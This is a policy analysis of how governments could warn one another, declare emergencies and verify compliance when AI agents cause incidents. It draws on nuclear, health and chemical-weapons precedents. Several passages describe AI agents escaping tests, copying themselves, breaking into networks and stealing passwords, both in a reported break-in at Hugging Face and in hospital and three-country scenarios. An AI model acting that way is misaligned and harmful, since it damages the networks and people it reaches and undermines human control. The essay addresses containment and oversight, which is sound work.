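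The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that it had taken place. Officials may have met or opened a line of communication without announcing it, but other countries and AI companies can't include a channel in their plans if they don't know it exists.

Military contacts were more active. The two countries' defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed on topics for a 2027 meeting. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*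 (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

Trade relations between the US and China were getting worse. In the days before 1 December, the US announced plans for new 20% tariffs and warned companies about doing business in China, while China restricted exports of advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the AI dialogue could lapse with it.

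### What the channel lacks

| | 1986 convention | 1963 hotline | 1971 accidents agreement | US-China AI channel, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Duty to warn | Means of talking | Duty to warn and to avoid misinterpretation | Means of talking |
| Trigger | A release that may affect another country | None | An unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war | "Incidents", undefined |
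| Contents | Detailed list | Up to the sender | Not listed in detail | Not published |
| Contacts | A named point in each country, available at all hours | Terminals serving both leaders | The hotline, for urgent messages | Not published |

The most basic gap is the lack of a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a market crash or the theft of a model would count.

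Chinese negotiators seem to see the same gaps. A person close to them told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two sides had been short of time in September and planned to take up specific questions in November. The account suggests that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour is a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report.

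Nobody has publicly named the people who would staff either end of the line. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance minister and a vice premier can't monitor reports of strange network traffic around the clock. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The duty officers would therefore need to know which incidents they can handle themselves and whom to alert about the rest.

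Rules on what a warning should contain could follow Article 5 of the nuclear convention. A first message might give the time of the incident, the systems affected, the model and its operator if known, the suspected cause, and whether the agent is still running. Later messages could list the network addresses the agent used and the passwords it stole, so that the receiving government could block it.

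Even a well-designed channel is useless if a government has no information to send. Triolo argues that the United States and China first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The United States relies on state laws such as California's, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cyber incidents, within an hour in the most urgent cases. But those rules are better suited to an organisation whose own network is under attack than to a developer whose AI agent has broken into someone else's network.

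### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose staff at a hospital in Chengdu discover an AI agent copying files on their network, and the laboratory's computers have stopped working. The traffic comes from a rented server in Singapore, and the agent's commands resemble those of an American model. Chinese officials would have at least four explanations to consider: the agent has escaped from an American developer's test, criminals are using an American model, a US intelligence agency is attacking, or someone else wants the attack to look American.

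The resemblance to an American model proves little, because customers in many countries can rent such models and anyone can download the open ones. In the first hours, the two governments could exchange messages like these:

| Time after discovery | China could send | The United States could send | Why Beijing might believe the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The time, the systems affected and the server's address, and a question: is anyone running a test? | Confirmation of receipt, a duty officer's name and "we don't know yet" | It has little reason to, beyond the speed of the reply |
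| 1 to 6 hours | Samples of the agent's commands and a request to preserve logs | The developers' answers and, if one of them finds the agent, the minute at which it will shut the agent down | The traffic stops at that minute |
| 6 to 24 hours | A list of the machines and accounts the agent reached | The agent's instructions and an extract from its logs | The extract matches the hospital's own logs |

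A bare denial would not help much, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both issue it. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack is deliberate. If Washington would deny responsibility either way, its denial gives Beijing no reason to change that estimate.

Now suppose a developer shuts down the agent at the announced minute and hands over matching logs. Beijing would expect this in, say, 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, its estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 20% to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3%. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any evidence that an attacker would struggle or be reluctant to provide.

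The message would be even better if Washington sent it before the hospital noticed anything, since a real attacker would rarely give up surprise. Sending it that early depends on domestic reporting. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so the US government could not have relied on OpenAI's own account to warn anyone in time.

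The hardest case for Washington is when criminals run a downloaded model on their own machines. No American company then has the logs or can stop the agent, and the US government can truthfully say only that it doesn't know who is responsible. The official on the line might also be unaware of a secret operation by an American intelligence agency, or have orders to deny it, so the message would be no more convincing than a bare denial.

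### Would the channel prevent a mistake?

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. He argues that it is currently unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would at least let them exchange evidence before one of them retaliated. The hospital case supports this argument when a developer can identify its agent. The two governments could also set up a hotline without settling their dispute over chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but sees dialogue as a way to build confidence.

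Beijing's failure to answer an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, is a serious objection to relying on crisis lines. Either government might leave a call unanswered in another tense week, and the caller might take silence as a sign of guilt. Chinese officials have also long been wary of crisis lines, which they fear encourage the United States to take more risks near China. But Beijing would have more reason to talk after an attack on a Chinese hospital, because it would want information, and Washington would have a strong interest in providing it if the attack was an accident.

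A warning can also reveal secrets. To show that an intrusion took place, the victim may have to disclose how it detects intruders. The developer's logs might reveal an unpatched flaw that thousands of other hospitals share, or the abilities of an unreleased model. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, so American officials would be reluctant to send Beijing a working method of attack. The two governments could limit the first messages to addresses, times and stolen passwords, and describe a flaw only once a repair was available. That would protect most secrets but leave out some of the evidence that makes a message believable.

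Gilad Abiri argues in a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin that a notification system has another limit, because it only works after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would do more to prevent incidents, but some agents will still escape, as those in the Hugging Face case did before any release.

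The secrecy problem is mainly a reason to limit what governments send through the channel. The risk of silence is harder to address, and it is a reason not to rely on a line that depends on two senior politicians and the state of the trade talks. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. American and Soviet operators tested the 1963 hotline every hour, often with passages from literature, so each side knew somebody was at the other end. The United States and China could start exchanging test messages before they agree on what counts as an incident.

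## How an international emergency is declared and met

After one government warns another about an event, somebody still has to decide whether it is an international emergency, and then companies and governments have to act. No organisation can declare such an emergency for AI. Public health has the most experience with this process, because the World Health Organization (WHO) has been able to declare international emergencies since 2007.

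### From a hospital ward to a declaration

WHO's power comes from the International Health Regulations. They define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The procedure combines articles unchanged since WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) with amendments that member states adopted in 2024, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces:

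1. A hospital or local health office reports something worrying. National officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.
2. They apply the "decision instrument" in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always counts. For other events they ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. Two yeses are enough.
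3. They notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
4. WHO can also begin with a press report or another country's tip. It then asks the government concerned for confirmation, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
5. WHO's Director-General consults that government. If they can't agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the question goes to an emergency committee of outside experts.
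6. The committee advises and the Director-General decides. The government can argue its case before the committee, but it can't postpone the meeting or veto the decision.

The threshold for notifying WHO is therefore much lower than for declaring an emergency. AI laws such as California's have no comparable first step. The break-in at Hugging Face was unusual and could easily have spread to other countries' systems, so it would have met two criteria on a similar list and triggered a notice within a day.

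The health procedure is slow by the standards of AI, however. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. Under the health rules, officials could take that long to notify WHO of an event after the report reached the capital, and the committee would not have to meet for at least another two days.

### What a declaration obliges states to do

A declaration by itself obliges states to do very little. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports, but these are only advice and expire after three months unless WHO extends them. WHO can't enter a country without permission, close a border or make a government spend money. But a declaration allows WHO to share information that a government gave it in confidence, and it gives health ministers a strong argument for more staff and money.

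Governments may also go further than WHO recommends. If a government holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. In May 2026, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda and advised against closing borders because people would then use informal crossings that are harder to monitor, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026).

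Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a higher level, a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must have spread widely across several countries, exceed the capacity of their health systems, cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid action by whole governments. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. WHO decided that the Ebola outbreak of May 2026 did not reach this level.

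The new text applies to 182 of 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. The United States, Italy and Israel rejected the amendments. Some of the others outside the new system had not refused to join it. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had longer to decide because they had earlier rejected the change that shortened the time for objections. Canada initially stayed out but later accepted the amendments, which took effect there on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty.

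### Too much, too late and too cautious

| | Influenza, 2009 | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 18 April, from the United States | 23 March, from Guinea | 31 December 2019, from a public notice in Wuhan |
| Declaration | 25 April | 8 August | 30 January |
| Days between them | 7 | 138 | 30 |
| Cases known at the time | About 25 confirmed | About 1,700 confirmed and suspected | About 7,800 confirmed |

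In 2009 WHO acted quickly, and critics then accused it of exaggerating the threat. The virus proved mild for most people, and governments had bought vaccines they did not use, partly under contracts that took effect when WHO announced a pandemic in June. A Council of Europe inquiry criticised WHO for wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Critics also suspected that the drug industry had influenced WHO, because it kept the names of its emergency committee members secret and some of its advisers had worked for vaccine makers.

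In 2011, an independent committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the secrecy and WHO's definition of a pandemic, which was based on how far a virus had spread and not on how ill it made people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that between 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, similar to an ordinary flu season, although the victims were much younger. An AI committee would probably face the same suspicion, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

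In 2014 WHO made the opposite mistake and declared an emergency too late. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients in West Africa, said in June that the Ebola epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency for another seven weeks. Internal emails later published by the Associated Press showed that senior officials worried a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. A review panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found "significant and unjustifiable delays". It also found that almost a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, so fears of economic harm had some basis.

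The emergency committee for COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were divided, and the Director-General waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, after a second meeting. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it a week earlier. But the panel was more troubled that most governments did little in February. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024) cites WHO's estimate of almost 15 million deaths.

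Stocking's panel proposed an intermediate alert to let WHO raise concern without declaring a full emergency. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" for the 2024 amendments but dropped it and instead added a level above a full emergency. For AI, the lower level would be more useful. If an AI system escaped but harmed nobody, the incident might deserve a joint technical meeting within a day, but few officials would risk calling it a global emergency.

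A fast declaration did not prevent a large Ebola epidemic in 2026. WHO declared an emergency when Congo's Ituri province had reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases, far fewer than in 2014. Six months later, WHO (2026) counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. No approved vaccine existed for this species of the virus, and fighting made it hard for health workers to reach patients. Uganda received the same international warning and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It had started with far fewer infections, but its ability to trace and isolate patients surely mattered more than the wording of the declaration.

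### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is meant to settle in advance who gets medical supplies in the next pandemic. A country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and manufacturers that use them would share vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Governments agreed on an exchange for influenza alone in 2011.

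During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO 20% of its output as it is produced, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Negotiators have not yet finished the agreement's annex, which has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

WHO member states disagree mainly about how to enforce the exchange of pathogen access for benefits. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to be able to access genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then hold a company to its obligations. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September 2026 talks called for binding contracts. Member states had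 also not yet agreed that month on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by an advocacy network of developing countries.

The annex was due in May 2026. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with progress but no agreed text, and negotiators plan three more rounds before the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiating before a crisis avoids the panic, but also the pressure to compromise that a crisis creates. WHO could declare a pandemic emergency now, but the agreement would not oblige any manufacturer to supply it with doses.

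In an AI version of the bargain, a country whose hospitals had been attacked by AI agents might share logs and copies of the agents' code, and developers might in return provide fixes and access to their best defensive models. Access to defensive tools is already a problem. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

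### Who could declare an AI emergency?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an emergency platform in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. The proposal would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited time in a "complex global shock", without creating a new permanent institution. His list of possible shocks included large-scale disruption in cyberspace, which would have covered runaway agents.

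States kept only part of this proposal in the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024. They recognised the UN's central role in responding to complex global shocks and upheld the Secretary-General's role in convening member states. But they asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. They left out the standing authority to act on his own judgement, which was the point of the proposal. Governments had feared that the platform would bypass them or interfere in their internal affairs.

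The Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members, can act once it determines that something threatens international peace. In September 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic such a threat, 41 days after WHO's declaration. It took five months to pass its first resolution on COVID-19, largely because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning WHO. Either country can veto a resolution, so the Council might not pass one on an AI emergency that involved an American or Chinese developer.

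The Council has discussed AI since 2023. At a meeting France convened on 23 September 2026, it heard from Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio of the UN Panel. Bengio told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", as The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. Two days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Council's remit.

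Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for international reporting of serious incidents and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The accounts of the meeting mention no decision. The day before, Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. That request is more modest than his platform, and Washington might accept it.

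National governments can each declare an emergency at home, but they would first need to agree on what counts as one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety policies did not agree on a threshold either.

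### Plans and exercises

China's general framework for emergencies runs from prevention and early warning to response and recovery. In April 2025 Xi called for "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that frontier developers' safety policies fit the early phases of that framework well, because they link tests for dangerous abilities to safeguards planned in advance. This overlap could give Chinese and foreign officials a common starting point, though the policies do more to prevent an emergency than to manage one.

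The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing plans for responding to cyber incidents. In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had run a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 AI experts from government and industry talked through an attack on an AI system. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that because AI crisis scenarios are so uncertain, the government should concentrate on informing policymakers and responding quickly rather than preparing for one particular disaster.

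RAND has simulated the meeting at which the most senior American security officials would advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one scenario, in which participants had to recommend a US response to a "robot insurgency". Such an exercise can show whether officials understand their options, but not whether the Chinese government would answer a call or an Indian data centre would switch off a server, because nobody with the power to do either takes part.

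### Three countries in 72 hours

At 8 a.m. on a Monday, a cloud company in Frankfurt notices that one customer is renting servers unusually fast with stolen credit cards. AI agents are running on the servers, copying themselves and using a flaw in popular remote-access software to steal more passwords. Similar agents are running in Virginia and Mumbai. The agents in Frankfurt and Virginia use a US developer's model through its paid interface. The agents in Mumbai use a downloaded model, which no developer can turn off.

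Detection depends mostly on the companies. EU rules give cloud providers 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, but the Frankfurt company might treat its case as ordinary card fraud. India requires organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours. Computer emergency response teams would probably be the first to see that the three cases are connected. The first such team began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a student's self-copying program spread to thousands of computers. Several hundred teams now exchange technical data through an international forum, often without involving diplomats. By Monday evening, the German team could have sent its Indian and American counterparts the agents' addresses and a copy of their code, but it couldn't have ordered anyone to use them.

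Finding out who is responsible takes longer. The American developer can trace the accounts that use its model, but it has no records from Mumbai. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, police in Germany and the United States can ask each other at any hour to preserve data, but India has not joined the convention. The agents might be following a criminal's instructions or acting without any. After the WannaCry software attacked computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, the US government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea. Responders in the scenario would have to act without knowing who was responsible, and governments would have to avoid retaliating until they knew.

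Shutting the agents down is quick in two of the countries. The developer can cancel the accounts in minutes under its terms of service, and the cloud companies can suspend the servers. If these companies refused, German police could seize machines, usually with a judge's order, and American investigators could seek a warrant, as the FBI did in 2021 to remove malicious code from hundreds of private servers. India's national response team can issue directions to data centres in Mumbai. None of these authorities can give an order in all three countries.

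The hard part is getting all three teams to act at the same time. If the teams in Frankfurt and Virginia acted on Monday night and the team in Mumbai on Wednesday, the agents still running in Mumbai could use stolen passwords to rent new servers elsewhere. The teams need to agree on an exact time, and to copy the servers' memory first so that investigators don't lose the evidence. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once a system controls substantial resources, which is a reason not to wait for perfect evidence. A developer could also switch off its whole model, but hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the agents might depend on it.

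Patching would begin on Tuesday if the software's maker could produce a repair that quickly. CISA can order US federal civilian agencies to install it, but not private companies, and most other owners decide for themselves. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw it exploited. Some machines would remain vulnerable to the agents long after the 72 hours.

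Each government would inform its own public. One might call the event a criminal attack and another runaway AI, while a third might block all traffic from the American developer, much as states closed their borders in 2014. Governments could issue a joint notice listing the software to repair and the addresses to block, advising against wider shutdowns, and acknowledging that nobody yet knew whether a person was in charge, but no international body is responsible for writing one.

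By Thursday morning, the companies and technical teams might have stopped most of the agents without anyone declaring an emergency. A declaration would probably come too late to start the response. It would be more useful if the Indian data centre's operators hesitated, or if new groups kept appearing for weeks, because it would put pressure on reluctant governments and help companies justify drastic steps to their customers.

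Preparation can also leave less to shut down in an emergency. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting where developers and users deploy AI systems and the tools and permissions they give them. An agent that can't open accounts or spend money would have trouble moving from Frankfurt to Mumbai.

If AI agents escape despite precautions, officials whom governments have authorised in advance could request a simultaneous shutdown, and cloud companies could agree beforehand to comply for 72 hours. A committee would then decide whether to extend the shutdown. This arrangement would let a few officials interrupt services on weak evidence, so the agreement would need to define narrowly what they could switch off and compensate customers cut off by mistake.

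## Whether AI needs an international agency with powers of inspection

An agreement to test AI models before release, or to shut down runaway agents together, works only if each country can tell whether the others are complying. Outside the European Union, no international body can make an AI developer open its records or data centres. Many people who want such a body have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The inspectors' methods rely on physical properties of uranium and plutonium, only some of which AI shares.

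### What leaders and scientists asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal on 21 September 2026. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
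- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

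Twenty-two leaders had signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why some news outlets counted 21 or 22 countries. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* later put the number of supporting countries at more than 30.

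The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). France hosted its own meeting in November, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Paris Call cites the Call for Control as groundwork and lists verification among the areas that need immediate results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

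Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call for Control is not binding and names no thresholds. The phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or merely approving the methods that states use to check each other. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the body just because the UN is involved, according to a Politico report relayed by DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

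On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI models that are skilled at hacking. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to oversee industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. Frontier models would at first be air-gapped, meaning they run on machines with no connection to outside networks. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urged developers to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments.

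Neither the Call nor the press accounts of the letter mention a right to enter a developer's premises. Some proposals from 2023 went further. In May, OpenAI's leaders suggested that an authority like the IAEA should be able to "inspect systems, require audits" and restrict how widely companies deploy their models. In October, Bengio and others called for a treaty that, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), would include a global limit on the computing used to train any model, a joint safety laboratory like the physics centre CERN, and a compliance commission similar to the IAEA.

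*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a more detailed plan to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. In 2025, the Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left they have not done so.

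### How nuclear inspection works

The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology at the UN in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which American experts wrote before the plan, doubted that inspectors alone could catch a government misusing its own plants.

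Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, insisted on keeping its veto and saw wide-ranging inspection as interference in its affairs. It abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan that December, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

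The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each government declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with the material itself by counting items, weighing containers and measuring radiation. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. If a government can't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no power to punish anyone.

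Nuclear inspectors need to know how much material must be missing to matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material a state might be able to make a bomb with. It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
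| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The timeliness goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. That takes weeks for separated plutonium but up to a year for low-enriched uranium, which the state would first have to enrich further. Inspectors therefore check separated plutonium about once a month.

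Even for nuclear material, the accounting isn't perfect. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That is why inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

A bigger weakness became clear in Iraq, where inspectors had been verifying what the government declared and had little power to look for anything else. Iraq had joined the treaty and passed its inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly.

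In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol to fix this. States that accept it must also report activities such as mining uranium and making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

Detecting a violation does not guarantee that it will be stopped. In 1992 the IAEA's analyses showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

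### Chips can be counted

An AI inspectorate would probably start by counting chips, because the most advanced ones come from a few factories and training a frontier model takes many of them. California's AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. The chips, with their cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator.

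Inspectors wouldn't be able to tell what the chips were doing from the building alone, since a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that serves customers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the weights it is working on, and that the developer be required to show which training run the record came from. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips.

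Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for a banned run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, and each chip's records show whether it was used in the run, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that was. For a run a tenth as large, they would need to check about 1,000 chips for the same chance. This sampling works only for declared chips. A government could copy Iraq and hide a second data centre, so inspectors would also need sales records from chip makers and the right to visit undeclared sites.

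Another problem with verification by computing power is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold saving each year. At a threefold annual saving, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. At a sixfold saving, it would take about 15 months. The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to train an equally capable model in 100 days.

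| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold saving a year | Chips needed, sixfold saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

The computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls over time, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The agency could lower its threshold every year through an annex that states update without a new treaty, but it would soon have to inspect universities and ordinary companies. The largest developers also benefit from more efficient training, so the most capable model at any time will probably still come from a very large data centre. Counting chips is therefore a reasonable way to monitor the most capable models, but it can only delay the spread of a particular ability, perhaps by a few years.

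### Weights can be copied

After a model is trained, the dangerous item is its file of weights, which is hard to track with the methods used to account for nuclear material. Inspectors can detect the theft of plutonium because some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours. The copy emits no radiation, and running it takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

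Regroup Playbook concludes that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for AI, because people can easily copy, modify and share software. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, quoted by Lenta.ru, similarly considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Both are largely right about finished models. But training still needs many chips, and inspectors could also check how well a developer protects its weights before anyone copies them.

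AI also leaves inspectors much less time. A state with separated plutonium needs weeks to make a bomb, so a monthly inspection has some chance of catching it in time. A model can do harm as soon as it runs, and the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, so occasional visits would be too slow. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an argument by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University that the release of a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any offence or reportable incident occurs. He wants developers to notify a regulator confidentially and reduce the risks before they release such a model. An AI agency would likewise have to do most of its work before release, or monitor developers continuously.

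Private ownership of the leading AI models is less of an obstacle to international inspection than it seems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected private chemical plants since 1997, including American and Chinese ones, under rules that protect trade secrets. This is probably a closer precedent for AI companies than nuclear inspection, because governments ran most of the early nuclear plants. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by the organisation's former head Ahmet Üzümcü and former Irish president Mary Robinson, draws on precedents from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

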